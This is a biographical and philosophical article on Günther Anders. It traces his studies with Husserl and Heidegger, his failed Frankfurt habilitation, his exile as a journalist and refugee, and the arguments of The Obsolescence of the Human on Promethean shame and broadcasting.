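# Günther Anders: life, main works and anti-nuclear activity

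## What did Anders learn from Husserl and Heidegger, and why did he get no university post in Germany?

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher known for *The Obsolescence of the Human*, a two-volume critique of technology (1956 and 1980), and for decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons. He was born Günther Stern in Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland, and first used Anders, which means "different", as a pen name. He fled to Paris in 1933, moved to the United States in 1936 and returned to Europe in 1950, settling in Vienna, where he made his living as a writer. He had studied under Husserl and Heidegger and planned to teach at a university, but he never held a professorship.

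Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), who supervised Anders's doctorate, founded phenomenology, a method of describing how things appear in experience, before any theory about them. A phenomenologist studying a melody, for example, describes how the listener still holds on to the last note while hearing the next, and leaves aside sound waves and nerves. By the end of the 1920s Anders had moved towards philosophical anthropology, a German school in which Max Scheler and Helmuth Plessner asked what distinguishes humans from other living things. To teach as a professor in Germany he needed a habilitation, a qualification after the doctorate that requires submitting a further thesis to a faculty. He wrote the thesis but never submitted it.

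### Family and school

Anders's parents, William and Clara Stern, were psychologists. They kept diaries on their three children's development, which they used in *Psychologie der frühen Kindheit* (Psychology of Early Childhood, 1914). During the First World War the family moved to Hamburg, where William Stern later helped found the university. The family was of Jewish descent but had given up nearly all religious tradition. William Stern used to say he felt far more German than Jewish. Anders believed him, but thought his father and his father's friends had been blind to how non-Jews saw them.

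In 1917 Anders's school sent him and his classmates to northern France to pick fruit for the German army, and the boys drilled there as a paramilitary unit. By his own account the others mistreated him as a Jew. He also made friends with a French boy whose father the Germans had shot, and the two of them founded a league of peoples. In one version of the story, they gave the league a Latin name, *unio populorum*, because it was the only language the boys shared. In another, they called it "Europam Unitam" and cut the letters E. U. into their palms, and the nurse who dressed the wounds joined as the third member. When his classmates found out, he said, they poured icy water over him every night and rubbed him with dirt. The details are plainly unreliable, though the bullying recurs in several of his accounts. In old age he counted the episode as the first of four breaks in his life, the last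 being Hiroshima.

### The doctorate under Husserl

Anders first studied philosophy with Ernst Cassirer and art history with Erwin Panofsky in Hamburg, and spent some time in Munich and Berlin. In 1921 he went to Freiburg, where Husserl held the chair and Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) was also teaching.

In his dissertation, *Die Rolle der Situationskategorie bei den "Logischen Sätzen"* (The Role of the Situation Category in "Logical Propositions"), Anders contradicted his supervisor, Husserl. Husserl wanted the phenomenologist to bracket the world, leaving open whether it exists and describing only what appears in consciousness. Anders objected that nobody can bracket the situation of the person who is thinking and speaking. His evidence came from words such as "I", "here" and "now". Someone who finds a slip of paper with the sentence "I am cold here" understands every word, but cannot tell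 what the sentence asserts, let alone whether it is true, without knowing who wrote it and where.

Husserl knew the problem. In his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01) he had held that an objective expression could in principle replace every word of this kind, with a name for "I" and a place and a date for "here" and "now". This doesn't remove the difficulty, since a reader can use a date or a place name only if he knows when and where he himself is. Husserl had a better reply available, which was that bracketing suspends a belief about the world but leaves the experience unchanged, so one can still describe the speaker's "here" as something experienced. Anders therefore needed the stronger claim that the situation is a fact in which people find themselves before they start to think, and not only a content of consciousness. He made that claim openly in "Aktualität", a 1924 essay, where he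 called standing in the midst of the facts a condition of all theory.

Here he was already closer to Heidegger than to Husserl. Heidegger was lecturing on what he called facticity, the fact that each person exists at a time and place he did not choose, and he wanted philosophy to begin there rather than with a detached observer. Anders never stopped agreeing with him on this, and even as a very old man and a bitter critic of Heidegger, he credited him with the breakthrough to ontology, the question of what it is to exist. Husserl had taught Anders to describe, and he remained good at it.

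Without the faculty's own records, the better date for Anders's doctorate is 1924, which is the year on the dissertation and the one his editors give. Many reference works date it to 1923, partly because Anders told the critic Fritz J. Raddatz in 1985 that he had taken it in 1923, at twenty-one. But in 1979 he had told the journalist Mathias Greffrath that he was twenty-two at the time, which points to July 1924 at the earliest.

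The only source for the story of the oral examination is the interview with Greffrath, fifty-five years after the event. Anders recalled that he and Husserl went for a walk every week, and that on one of these walks Husserl promised not to test him on the history of philosophy. The examination, held in Husserl's flat, began with Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century thinker about whom Anders suspected Husserl knew little more than he did, and then moved on to Fichte. Anders got through, sweating, and asked for an explanation. Husserl sent him to Frau Husserl, who was stirring soup in the kitchen. She had told her husband that Stern could do phenomenological analyses with ease but probably knew no history, and had made him promise to ask about it. The anecdote is polished, and Anders may have embellished it. He did admit to the gap in his education, however, and said he read Hegel only after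 leaving university.

### The quarrel of 1925

Anders spent the winter of 1924–25 in Marburg, where Heidegger was now professor. In Heidegger's seminar he met the future political philosopher Hannah Arendt, whom he married in 1929.

In August 1925 Plessner, then a lecturer in Cologne, agreed to print a piece by Anders in his new journal, the *Philosophischer Anzeiger*. The piece had begun as a review of a book by Arnold Metzger, a former assistant of Husserl's. Plessner found it too aphoristic, and Anders rewrote it so thoroughly that he compared it to the ship of Theseus. He titled the result "Über Gegenstandstypen" (On Types of Object). Then his friend Hans Jonas introduced him to Heidegger's lectures of that summer, where he found analyses very like his own. *Being and Time* would not appear for another two years, so Anders had no publication to cite. He wrote to Heidegger about the similarity.

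On 10 October Anders wrote to Plessner that Heidegger's answer had astonished him. He said that Heidegger had not even seen the essay and was turning his own inhibition about publishing into a ban on publishing for his pupils. Anders added that he would of course not withdraw the essay.

Heidegger gave his side in a letter to Arendt, with whom he was then having a secret affair, on 18 November. He complained that only Herr Stern could permit himself such a thing, since Stern had for years got hold of everything Heidegger said in classes and seminars. He told her he had replied that he did not think of publishing when he could not decide which thoughts were his own and which were another man's. He added that Stern was perhaps one of the worst, but that such experiences made him wonder whether teaching deserved so much of his strength.

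Neither Anders's inquiry nor the original of Heidegger's answer is among the two men's papers, so these reports are the only evidence of what they wrote. The reports fit together fairly well. In the reply as he quoted it, Heidegger snubbed Anders with a remark about his own habits. He did not forbid anything, but a young man without a post could easily have heard a ban in it. The remark also has nothing to do with Heidegger's slowness to publish, although Anders read it that way. The suspicion of theft looks unfair, because Anders had raised the matter himself, and when the essay came out in 1926 he stated in footnotes that it owed much to Heidegger and used some of his terms. The editor of the letters between Arendt and Heidegger connects the complaint with a manuscript on "Umwelt – Zustand – Widerstand" (environment, state, resistance). Anders never published anything under that title,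 but the dates fit the essay for Plessner.

*Eine Liebe in Deutschland*, an article about Arendt and Heidegger in the Marburg university journal, reports that Heidegger ranked Anders lowest among his pupils. The November letter shows his irritation, but "one of the worst" there refers to borrowing, not to a lack of talent.

### Plessner and estrangement from the world

Anders moved often between Hamburg, Freiburg and Paris over the next three years. His letters to Plessner place him in Hamburg in the spring of 1926, in Freiburg in June and in Paris from August, which makes it hard to believe some accounts that he was Scheler's assistant in Cologne that year. Anders said only that he had talked a good deal with Scheler, no longer quite as a pupil and not yet as an equal.

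In 1928 he published his first book, *Über das Haben* (On Having), subtitled "Seven Chapters on the Ontology of Knowledge". The title piece had started as a sequel to the essay on objects. Philosophers distinguish the "is" that joins a thing to its property ("the leaf is green") from the "is" of existence ("there is a leaf"). Anders thought that "having" lay between the two and needed its own analysis. In old age he still considered his early thoughts on having a body worth developing. In the book he also mocks Heidegger's thought as a philosophy for trees.

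Anders now wanted a theory of the human being that took account of bodies and animals, and Plessner's work offered one. In a birthday letter of 1977, he thanked Plessner for leading him out of Heidegger's hostility to natural science and wrote that his own development was unthinkable without him. He may have exaggerated for the occasion, but he had told Plessner as early as April 1926 that their basic approaches were alike, and in August 1929 he admitted that the work he was planning resembled Plessner's new book, *Die Stufen des Organischen und der Mensch* (1928).

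The plan became a lecture, "Die Weltfremdheit des Menschen" (The Human Being's Estrangement from the World), which he gave to the Kant Society in Frankfurt in February 1930 under the title "Freedom and Experience". Weltfremdheit ordinarily means unworldliness, but Anders used it for a condition of the human species. He argued that an animal knows beforehand what will matter to it and perceives no more than it anticipates. Humans know in advance only that there will be some world, and must learn from experience which one. They are in the world, but at a distance from it. Because no particular world fits them, they must make one, and this makes them free. Art, science and politics all follow from this lack. In the later, French version, he wrote that artificiality is the nature of man.

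Much of this is in Plessner, who had already written of a "law of natural artificiality" and called humans constitutively homeless. Anders's own contribution was to start from knowledge. He read the old distinction between what people know before experience and what they learn from it as a sign of how loosely humans are attached to the world. His argument is weak on animals, which serve mainly as a contrast to humans. Many animals learn, and perceive things for which nothing prepared them. He later lost interest in the comparison for a different reason. In *The Obsolescence of the Human*, he remarked that people live among light-bulb factories and radio sets, not against a background of bees and chimpanzees.

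Anders published the lecture in exile, in French, as two articles in the journal *Recherches philosophiques*: "Une interprétation de l'a posteriori" (1934–35), which Emmanuel Levinas translated, and "Pathologie de la liberté" (1936–37). Joachim Fischer, a historian of philosophical anthropology, thinks Jean-Paul Sartre and Maurice Merleau-Ponty probably picked up some of Scheler's and Plessner's ideas through the second article. A German edition did not appear until 2018.

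### Was Heidegger's philosophy only seemingly concrete?

Anders criticized his teacher in an English-language paper, "On the Pseudo-Concreteness of Heidegger's Philosophy" (1948). Heidegger had promised to describe human existence as people live it in their daily business. Anders objected that the daily business Heidegger described was that of a village cobbler. On his reading, the human being in *Being and Time* uses a hammer and worries about death, but is never hungry, belongs to no class and has no factory job, so Heidegger's account leaves out hunger, the economy and machines. Anders also rejected the formula "being-in-the-world" as half the truth, since humans are also part of the world, as natural bodies with needs.

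A defender of Heidegger could say that this criticism mistakes the purpose of *Being and Time*. Heidegger was looking for structures that belong to any human life, and the hammer merely illustrates how people deal with things in use, including a lathe. His examples are also less rustic than Anders made out, since they include a car's direction indicator, public transport and newspapers. The defence is much weaker on the body. Heidegger noted in the book that bodily nature raised problems of its own, but he declined to treat them. Every human being has to eat, so an account of "care" as the basic structure of existence that leaves out food is incomplete by Heidegger's own standard.

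Herbert Marcuse, who had been Heidegger's assistant, had come to the same conclusion. He recalled that *Being and Time* had at first seemed to him and his friends a truly concrete philosophy, but that by about 1932 they had begun to find the concreteness false. Theodor W. Adorno adopted Anders's term and credited him with it.

In 1979 Anders claimed that, on a visit in 1926 or 1927, he had told Heidegger that a philosophy of rootedness left out people who were at home in many places and could have ominous political consequences. The joke about trees in the 1928 book makes the first criticism credible. The only evidence for the political warning is Anders's own account, given decades after Heidegger had joined the Nazi party.

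### The failed habilitation in Frankfurt

The lecture of February 1930 also served as an informal application. The audience included the theologian and philosopher Paul Tillich, the sociologist Karl Mannheim, Adorno, and Max Horkheimer, who would soon direct the Institute for Social Research. Encouraged by the response, Anders and Arendt moved to Frankfurt, where he hoped to qualify under Tillich. Kurt Riezler, the university's chief administrator, supported him.

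He offered a thesis on music, *Philosophische Untersuchungen über musikalische Situationen* (Philosophical Investigations of Musical Situations). Elisabeth Young-Bruehl, Arendt's biographer, writes that the Frankfurt circle suggested this unlucky subject to him. He had been working on the philosophy of music since at least January 1926 and had put it aside by August 1929 in favour of anthropology, so the suggestion may have revived the idea but did not create it. He finished the thesis in Frankfurt, but it was not published until 2017.

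Young-Bruehl gives Adorno most of the blame and says that Adorno found the thesis unsatisfactory from a Marxist point of view. Anders also suspected Adorno for decades. In August 1963 he reproached Adorno by letter for his attitude to the plan and his "steps" against it. Adorno answered in October that he remembered objecting to the text's thoroughly Heideggerian language and manner, and to its narrow basis in the actual craft of composition. He did not mention Marxism, and he denied that he had been guarding his own territory. In December Anders fully agreed that the basis had been far too narrow, but replied that the Heideggerian language was a worn-out remnant from Freiburg, which Adorno had mistaken for his newest suit.

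There is no known evidence that Adorno took any formal step, and he had no vote. For much of the period he was a candidate himself, and he qualified under Tillich in February 1931 with a thesis on Kierkegaard. But Tillich listened to him, and Adorno's low opinion probably made Tillich, already a hesitant supervisor, more hesitant.

Anders told the story differently in public. In 1979 he said that Tillich, Mannheim and the psychologist Max Wertheimer had asked him to be patient, because the Nazis would govern for a year or so and fail, and the university would then give him his habilitation. He thought this childish. People did talk like that after the Nazis' great gains in the September 1930 election, though the forecast of a Nazi government two years ahead sounds a little too neat. In 1983, in Frankfurt, he blamed the increasingly tense political atmosphere and added that he had kept the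 thesis in a drawer because Adorno was far ahead of him in the field. He was accepting the city's Adorno Prize that day, an awkward occasion to repeat the old accusation. Horkheimer also blamed politics, in a 1937 reference meant to help Anders get a grant. He wrote that but for events in Germany Anders would by then have been well advanced in a university career.

These explanations are compatible, and all are probably partly true. The political situation gave a supervisor with doubts about the thesis, and a friend who confirmed them, a kind reason to put the candidate off. The thesis never went to the faculty, so no committee judged it. Even if it had been accepted, Anders could not have taught for long. In 1933 the new government removed Tillich, Mannheim, Horkheimer and Wertheimer from their posts, and Adorno, who had qualified, lost his licence to teach.

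Anders had not waited. In the autumn of 1931 he went to Berlin with Arendt and looked for work on a newspaper.

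## How did he live and write as a journalist and a refugee, from 1931 to 1950?

Anders got his newspaper job through the playwright Bertolt Brecht. He had given a talk on Frankfurt radio called "Bert Brecht as a Thinker", and in Berlin he went to see Brecht and asked for help. The next day, according to Anders, Brecht telephoned Herbert Ihering, who ran the arts pages of the *Berliner Börsen-Courier*. With Anders sitting beside him, Brecht told Ihering that Anders would write for the paper regularly, starting the following day.

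Anders said that he then wrote for the paper almost every day. Heinz Scheffelmeier, who compiled Anders's bibliography, found 56 of his articles in the paper between 1931 and 1933, about one every nine days. The count may omit unsigned pieces, but there would have to be hundreds of them for Anders's claim to be true.

Anders and Brecht never became close, partly because Brecht took him for a follower of Heidegger. Anders said he once read Brecht a passage from Marx and pretended it was by Hegel, whom Brecht despised, and Brecht jeered. Anders then read him some Hegel, pretending it was by Marx, and Brecht was delighted. When Anders confessed, Brecht threw him out, though they later made up.

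In the autumn of 1932 a group of intellectuals met in Anders's flat to discuss Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. At first they dismissed the book as rubbish, and Anders needed some time to persuade them that its skilful rhetoric made it dangerous. He claimed to have read it years earlier, giving the year as 1927 in one passage of his memoirs and 1928 in another.

His most important philosophical work of these years was an essay on Alfred Döblin's novel *Berlin Alexanderplatz*, about a released convict who tries to make an honest living in Berlin. In a 1936 letter to Horkheimer, published in *Gut, dass wir einmal die hot potatoes ausgraben* (2022), an edition of his correspondence, Anders called the essay an analysis of the world of the unemployed, whose social role, language and world all break down. The unemployed lack the freedom to make a world, which his 1930 lecture had ascribed to all humans,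 because they have no part in the work by which others make one. Anders had thus begun to ask about society rather than the species. He intended the essay for the *Neue Rundschau*, a literary monthly, but it did not appear until 1965.

### The change of name

Anders first used his new name in the *Börsen-Courier*. In 1979 he told Greffrath that Ihering had objected to printing half the paper's articles under the name Günther Stern. By his account, he suggested that Ihering call him something different ("anders" in German), and Ihering took him literally. But Eckhard Wittulski, who wrote a dissertation on Anders in 1992, found five completely different versions of how the name came about.

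The historian Harold Marcuse also tells the joke in *Günther Anders (Guenther Anders; Gunther Anders) on the Web*, but says the editor wanted a different name because he had too many writers called Stern. Marcuse is Herbert Marcuse's grandson and knew Anders in the 1980s, so he may have heard this from Anders. In other versions, the editor wanted fewer Jewish-sounding names in the paper, or Anders wanted to stop readers from connecting him with his well-known parents.

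The 1979 version is the least likely, because Anders published one article every nine days, not enough to fill half a newspaper. The other reasons are compatible with one another, and no document from 1931 shows which of them applied. In 1978 Anders denied that he had wanted to sound Nordic, but we can't infer from this what Ihering wanted. Anders certainly knew how the change of name could look, because in June 1953, when he hoped for a post in Stuttgart, he told Horkheimer that he would use the name Stern there as well, so as not to seem to be hiding that he was a Jew.

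He told Greffrath that he had used the name Anders for everything except philosophy, which is roughly true of the 1930s. He published a novella as Anders in 1935 and signed his philosophical articles and book reviews Stern. After the war he stopped making this distinction. In December 1952 he told Horkheimer, in a letter signed Günther Stern, that he had signed all his recent publications Anders.

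His other recollections call for similar caution. They were usually based on real events, but he got dates wrong, inflated numbers and changed the endings to make better stories. He said, for instance, that Germany had stripped him of his citizenship in 1933 because he had warned people in Paris about Hitler. But this happened in April 1938, and the German government's official gazette listed him as ten years younger than he was.

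### *Die molussische Katakombe*

Anders began his anti-fascist novel, *Die molussische Katakombe* (The Molussian Catacomb), in Berlin. It takes place in a dark underground prison in Molussia, an invented country under a dictatorship. An old prisoner, Olo, tells stories about the world above to a younger one, Yegussa, who has to learn them so that he can teach them to the next prisoner. Many of the stories are about lying. Rulers spread a useful lie, and people who gain nothing from it repeat it until everyone takes it for granted. The prisoners resist in the same way, by passing on what they know to be true.

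Brecht recommended the manuscript to the publisher Kiepenheuer shortly before Hitler became chancellor, after which there was no hope of printing it in Germany. Christian Dries (2019), a specialist on Anders, writes that Anders worked on the fable in Paris, influenced by recent events, while other accounts date it to 1931–33. Both can be right, because Anders kept rewriting it. His papers include a version from 1936, and he revised it again in New York. The novel came out in 1992, the year he died.

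### Flight and Paris

Young-Bruehl writes that Anders left Berlin on 27 February 1933. The Reichstag, the German parliament building, burned that night. Anders himself said he left in early March. Dries writes that he left immediately after the fire, which is the most plausible date because the government suspended basic rights on 28 February and the police were arresting its opponents.

By the usual account, Anders was in danger because the Gestapo had found his name in Brecht's address book. In another version, the book was Brecht's diary, and the story of its seizure was a false rumour. The Gestapo did not exist until late April 1933, so the usual account is wrong at least about which police force was involved. But a Jewish journalist with communist friends already had reason enough to leave, and a rumour like this would have convinced him to go.

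He wrote in his diaries that seven storm troopers shared his compartment on the night train as far as Cologne, singing about knives and Jewish blood, while he hid behind his raincoat and pretended to sleep. The song he quotes was well known among storm troopers, so they may well have sung it, although some readers have doubted that they would have sung so openly about murder. Nobody can check the rest of his account.

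Arendt followed him to Paris later that year. Exiles had no right to work there. Anders recalled that officials asked exiles who could pay for residence papers where they had got the money, and threatened to deport those who could not pay. He gave private lessons and often went hungry. He saw Döblin and the critic Walter Benjamin, his cousin, among others. Asked decades later whether they had philosophized together, he said they had been anti-fascists first, second and third. His novella "Der Hungermarsch" (The Hunger March) won an émigré prize, which he said the novelist Heinrich Mann had awarded.

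In 1934 he gave a lecture on Franz Kafka, titled "Theology without God", at the Institut d'Études Germaniques in Paris. He published a longer version in the *Neue Rundschau* in 1947, and a short book, *Kafka – pro und contra*, in 1951. He rejected the common view of Kafka as a religious writer and called him a shamefaced atheist, who no longer believed but could not give up the attitudes of belief. Anders saw Kafka's heroes as outsiders trying to get in rather than prisoners trying to get out. One example is the land surveyor in *The Castle*, whom the village never accepts. Anders credited Kafka with making the heroes' world look mad in a way that lets readers recognise the madness of their own.

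Anders objected to Kafka on moral grounds. He thought Kafka's heroes revere the power that shuts them out only because it is power, and he feared that Germans, so soon after Hitler, would learn the wrong lesson from them. The objection is serious, but Anders assumes that Kafka shared his heroes' humility. The officials in *The Castle* are lazy and lecherous, and the novel can just as well be read as a satire on people who look up to them. Anders told Plessner in 1954 that his book on Kafka had caused a stir.

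### Horkheimer's invitation

Horkheimer had moved the Institute for Social Research to New York in 1934. When he visited Paris in January 1936, he let Anders know through a mutual acquaintance that he would like to help him get to America. Anders explained on 25 February that the German authorities had refused to renew his passport and that he had only a provisional French travel document. Consulates were reluctant to put visas in such papers, so he needed to show them as much evidence of future work as possible. He wrote that the best evidence would be an invitation to collaborate with the Institute.

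Anders also suggested what the invitation could say. The Institute could mention a book on the Enlightenment from Lessing to Marx, for which he already had the material, or a "sociology of the immediate", which would trace feelings to the social conditions that produce them. He apologised for asking Horkheimer to make up such an invitation, and added what he called a non-fictional request, that the Institute's journal print his essay on Döblin.

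In its letter of 14 March, the Institute offered him editorial work, regular reviewing and a possible place for his studies in its research programme. It also promised a salary high enough for him to work "without the burden of material worries". Anders forwarded the letter to the American consulate, where his chances of a visa were by then fairly good, and expected it to secure one. He got the visa on 28 May. On 5 June he thanked Horkheimer again and said how much the letter had helped. A week later he sailed from the Riviera on the *Roma*, and he reached New York around 21 June.

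Little came of the collaboration. Anders had agreed to write an article on photomontage for the journal, but in November he admitted that he had not delivered it. He had often been ill and was still waiting for pictures from the artist John Heartfield. He proposed a critique of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap instead, complaining that Carnap criticized words but not the people who had an interest in using them. Horkheimer replied that the Institute was already preparing something on the subject and that Anders could at most take on part of it. Horkheimer published his own attack on Carnap's school in 1937, but Anders's critique never appeared.

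The journal printed a dozen of his reviews between 1937 and 1939, including those of Bertrand Russell's *Power* and a work of Nazi anthropology, but did not accept the Döblin essay. The invitation served its purpose of getting a colleague out of Europe, though Anders wrote neither of the two projects in it and never joined the Institute.

### Jobs in New York and California

During the first months his father, who now had a chair at Duke University in North Carolina, sent him money. Then Anders lived on what he called odd jobs, including tutoring the young daughter of the songwriter Irving Berlin. In 1939 he moved to Los Angeles and tried to break into the film industry. He wrote a script for Charlie Chaplin, but an agent threw it away.

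He also worked in factories, and later said that he could not have written *The Obsolescence of the Human* without this experience. In 1979 he said the factories were in Los Angeles, but the editors of his letters place them in New York. He may have worked in both cities. Most philosophers of technology had never done paid factory work.

In March 1941 he found work cleaning costumes in a Hollywood warehouse. According to his diary, they included copies of the boots worn by the storm troopers he had fled. He begins the entry by remarking that he had found a job although the authorities classed him as an enemy alien. But Germans in the United States were not enemy aliens until the country entered the war that December, so Anders must have misdated the entry or reworked it before he published the diary in 1967. The job is not in doubt, but the diary is not a reliable record of what he was thinking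 on a given day.

He lodged for a time with Herbert Marcuse in Santa Monica. Brecht, Adorno, Horkheimer and Thomas Mann lived in the area, and some of the exiles occasionally met to discuss philosophy. Anders felt that none of these circles took him seriously. Brecht thought he wasn't Marxist enough, and academics disapproved of his refusal to write about other people's philosophy. He was also proud, and when Horkheimer sent him home from a visit with a bag of apples, tomatoes and tinned fish, he called Horkheimer's chauffeur to take it back. In California he made his first notes on Promethean shame, the embarrassment people feel when faced with the quality of manufactured things.

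In 1943 he returned to New York to work for the Office of War Information, the government agency that broadcast news to Germany and the occupied countries. He left after a few months. By his account, his superiors wanted him to translate a book about Japan into German, and he refused because he thought it fascist in spirit. Other exiles were eager for such jobs, and he said the agency recorded him as "feeble minded" for giving his up. The story rests only on his testimony, but it fits his later habit of turning down positions and prizes on principle.

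In 1949 he published a short paper in English, "The Acoustic Stereoscope", on experiments in which he used two simultaneous sound sources to give radio a sense of space. Five years later he told Plessner that the paper had reached the industry and become the basis of a business worth millions, but that he had earned nothing from it. He was wrong that the business was based on his paper, since Alan Blumlein had applied for a British patent on stereo sound in 1931 and Walt Disney had released *Fantasia* with multichannel sound in 1940.

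Anders eventually taught as a lecturer at the New School for Social Research, a New York university that employed many exiles. Before appointing him, the school questioned him closely about how well he knew Brecht. Some accounts date his start to 1947, but his surviving lectures date from 1949, and the edition of his letters gives 1949–50. He gave sixteen lectures on the philosophy of art and a course on the philosophy of culture. He had published little in America, mostly reviews, poems and short papers, but when he returned to Europe in the spring of 1950 he had a crate of unfinished manuscripts.

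### Auschwitz and Hiroshima

Anders counted four breaks in his life. The second was Hitler's rise to power, the third was the news of the death camps and the fourth was the bombing of Hiroshima. Bischof, Dawsey and Fetz also treat Auschwitz, Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the turning points of his thought in *The Life and Work of Günther Anders*.

When Benjamin died on the French–Spanish border in 1940, Anders published a poem in the émigré newspaper *Aufbau* about the few who remained and their duty to the dead. He had known since early in the war that the Nazis were killing Jews, but he learned the scale of the murders only around its end, from reports and photographs. He also heard of the German defeat only as news, in New York, and wrote that merely knowing of something was far weaker than living through it.

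He heard about Hiroshima on the radio on 6 August 1945, as one news item among several, while at table with the family of his second wife, the Austrian writer Elisabeth Freundlich. In one interview he said he grasped the meaning at once, while the others, educated and politically alert people of the left, did not. In another he said only that he had believed he understood it. In 1979 he called 6 August the first day of a new era, in which humanity could wipe itself out.

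Even so, he said, for years he could not write about the bomb. He managed it only in 1950 or 1951, in Europe, when he began the essay on blindness to the apocalypse that became part of *The Obsolescence of the Human*. A piece in his published diaries on the possible end of mankind, "Die beweinte Zukunft" (The Mourned Future), seems to contradict him, because he dated it New York, 1946. But the same diaries date his status as an enemy alien nine months too early, so the 1946 date is weak evidence against his account.

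## What did he write in Vienna, and what does his main book argue?

Anders moved to Vienna because it was the home city of his wife, Elisabeth Freundlich (Mosshammer 2012, *Der Begriff der Geschichte bei Günther Anders*). He became an Austrian citizen in 1951 but never grew attached to the place. When Herbert Marcuse asked him in 1967 why he stayed in such a reactionary country, Anders answered that every country was the wrong one and that he used Vienna only as his "headquarters".

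### The professorships

There is no sign that an East German university ever made Anders an offer, although some accounts say that he turned down chairs in Halle and Berlin. The philosopher Ernst Bloch, who taught in Leipzig, told a friend in July 1949 that he had proposed Anders for Halle. In October 1950 Bloch wrote to Anders that Leipzig, Berlin, Halle or Jena might be possible, but that he could not settle anything by post, and nothing came of it.

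Anders also tried West Germany, asking Adorno in March 1951 about the state of the universities there. Adorno drafted a prickly but informative reply and showed it to Horkheimer, who noted underneath that Anders's letter was ingratiating and insolent. Horkheimer recommended a two-line postcard instead and called Anders a "Dreckskerl", roughly "filthy swine". Adorno never sent the draft. Two years later Anders had a chance to prepare the German version of *The Authoritarian Personality*, the Institute's American study of prejudice. He needed the money but objected to the study's methods and declined. He told the Institute's manager, Friedrich Pollock, that he had never learned to suit his arguments to his needs.

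In December 1954 Plessner asked Anders for a list of his publications, because a university Plessner could not name was looking for an associate professor of philosophy and sociology. Anders was delighted. He replied that he had a passion for teaching but little opportunity to do it, though he was reluctant to go anywhere as exposed as Berlin. The university turned out to be the Free University in West Berlin. Plessner soon worried that it wanted more sociology than Anders could offer, and in June 1955 he reported that it had probably settled on a local man.

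In 1957 the Free University considered Anders again, this time for a full chair. The dean, Uvo Hölscher, told him he was on the list of candidates and asked for a curriculum vitae. Anders had a good chance of getting the professorship, but on 25 August, before the university had made an offer, he asked the dean to look for someone else.

Anders turned down the post mainly because of the crate of manuscripts from America. He wrote that leaving them unfinished would betray the years in which he had kept working under difficult conditions. He admitted that the post tempted him. It would have given him real pupils in place of the invented ones in his dialogues, and the first secure income since his youth, which he needed all the more because his arthritis was getting worse. But he considered philosophy a heretical activity and thought that nobody could take a salary for contradicting. He cited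 Spinoza, who had refused a chair at Heidelberg in 1673 because he did not know how far his freedom to philosophize would extend.

Anders had wanted such a job less than three years earlier, so the principle cannot be the whole explanation. He had since published a successful book. In old age he said that a purely academic post would have seemed a betrayal, because it would have kept him from political action. He did not mention politics in his letter to the dean, but six days later he told Plessner that he expected to be writing about the atom bomb without a break for months and years. He probably had both reasons in 1957 and gave the dean the more tactful one.

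### Radio work and occasional philosophy

Anders lived mostly on the radio scripts he reluctantly wrote for German stations. He could not afford to translate Marcuse's book on Freud, because the publisher's fee would not have covered even his modest expenses. His arthritis often kept him from typing, so he dictated.

The first volume of *The Obsolescence of the Human* went on sale at the end of 1956. Anders told Marcuse that he had cobbled it together, according to Pollman's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*. Its four essays discuss a man's behaviour in a museum, radio and television, a play by Samuel Beckett, and the hydrogen bomb. "Antiquiertheit", the German word in the title, is itself old-fashioned and means that something has fallen behind the times.

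Anders called his method occasional philosophy (Gelegenheitsphilosophie) and described it as a cross between metaphysics and journalism. He began with a particular event or object that puzzled him and asked what had to be true of the world for such a thing to exist. He still described things as Husserl had taught him, but he applied the method to subjects Husserl probably would not have chosen, such as the television set.

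The essays share a subject that Anders called the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods for humans. He argued that every human faculty has its own limit. People's power to make things has grown enormously, while their imagination, feelings and conscience have barely changed. The human body has not kept up with machines either. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, points out that Anders compared the gap to Marx's view that ideas lag behind the economy, but regarded that lag as just one example of a wider pattern. Anders also reversed the argument of his 1930 lecture on estrangement from the world, saying that humans had now made themselves a world that no longer fitted them.

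### Promethean shame

The first essay opens with an entry from Anders's 1942 Californian diary about visiting a museum of technology with a companion. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, the man lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that the man was ashamed of his hands because they were clumsy and outdated next to such precise machines.

Promethean shame is a person's shame at having been born rather than manufactured, not at anything he has done. Nobody designed him, and no engineer can produce an improved model. He is also irreplaceable, which Anders counted as a disadvantage. When a light bulb burns out, another of the same series replaces it, so the design outlasts each bulb. Anders called this "industrial Platonism" because Plato's ideas also outlast the things that resemble them.

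In *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Fuchs distinguishes three stages in the essay. People lose control over the machines they work with, then feel ashamed of not being things, and finally look down on themselves and side with the machines. Anders had seen some of this in American factories. He wrote that a worker who cannot keep pace with the assembly line notices himself only as a useless remainder.

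Another of his examples concerns General Douglas MacArthur, who in Fuchs's summary fed data into a computer to work out whether the United States should intervene in Korea. The story is doubtful, since President Truman had decided to intervene before MacArthur took command of the United Nations forces. Anders used it to argue that a computer can process only quantities, so deaths and devastated countries are counted as profit and loss, and afterwards nobody feels responsible for the result.

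The museum scene is weak evidence for a new emotion, because visitors put their hands behind their backs for many reasons, including that they may not touch the exhibits. Anders also held that shame hides itself, which makes the theory very hard to refute. His argument about the factory is stronger, because the machine there does set a standard that the worker fails to meet.

### Radio and television

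Anders finished the second essay, "The World as Phantom and Matrix", in September 1954, before Austria had a television service. He relied on what he had seen in America.

Anders started from the fact that broadcasting delivers the world to people's homes. A viewer who watches a live football match in his living room sees more than a picture, because the match is happening as he watches, but he is not there. Anders called such half-present things phantoms. The viewer can summon them and switch them off, but he cannot answer or intervene. Millions of people consume the same programme, each alone or in a family that no longer talks, and Anders called them "mass hermits". He added that they work unpaid, because by watching they turn themselves into the uniform customers that industry needs, and that they even pay for the equipment.

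Once more people see the broadcast than the event, and the broadcast has the greater consequences, the organizers begin to arrange the event to suit it, for example by timing a party conference for the evening news. The event becomes a matrix, or mould, from which the broadcaster casts the copies that matter. The copies in turn shape the viewers, who learn from them what to expect of the world and so fail to notice anything else. Dries (2024), in *Nachgefragt bei der Günther-Anders-Forschungsstelle*, extends the term "matrix" to technology in general. He explains that Anders saw devices as moulds for everyday behaviour, rather than neutral objects at our disposal.

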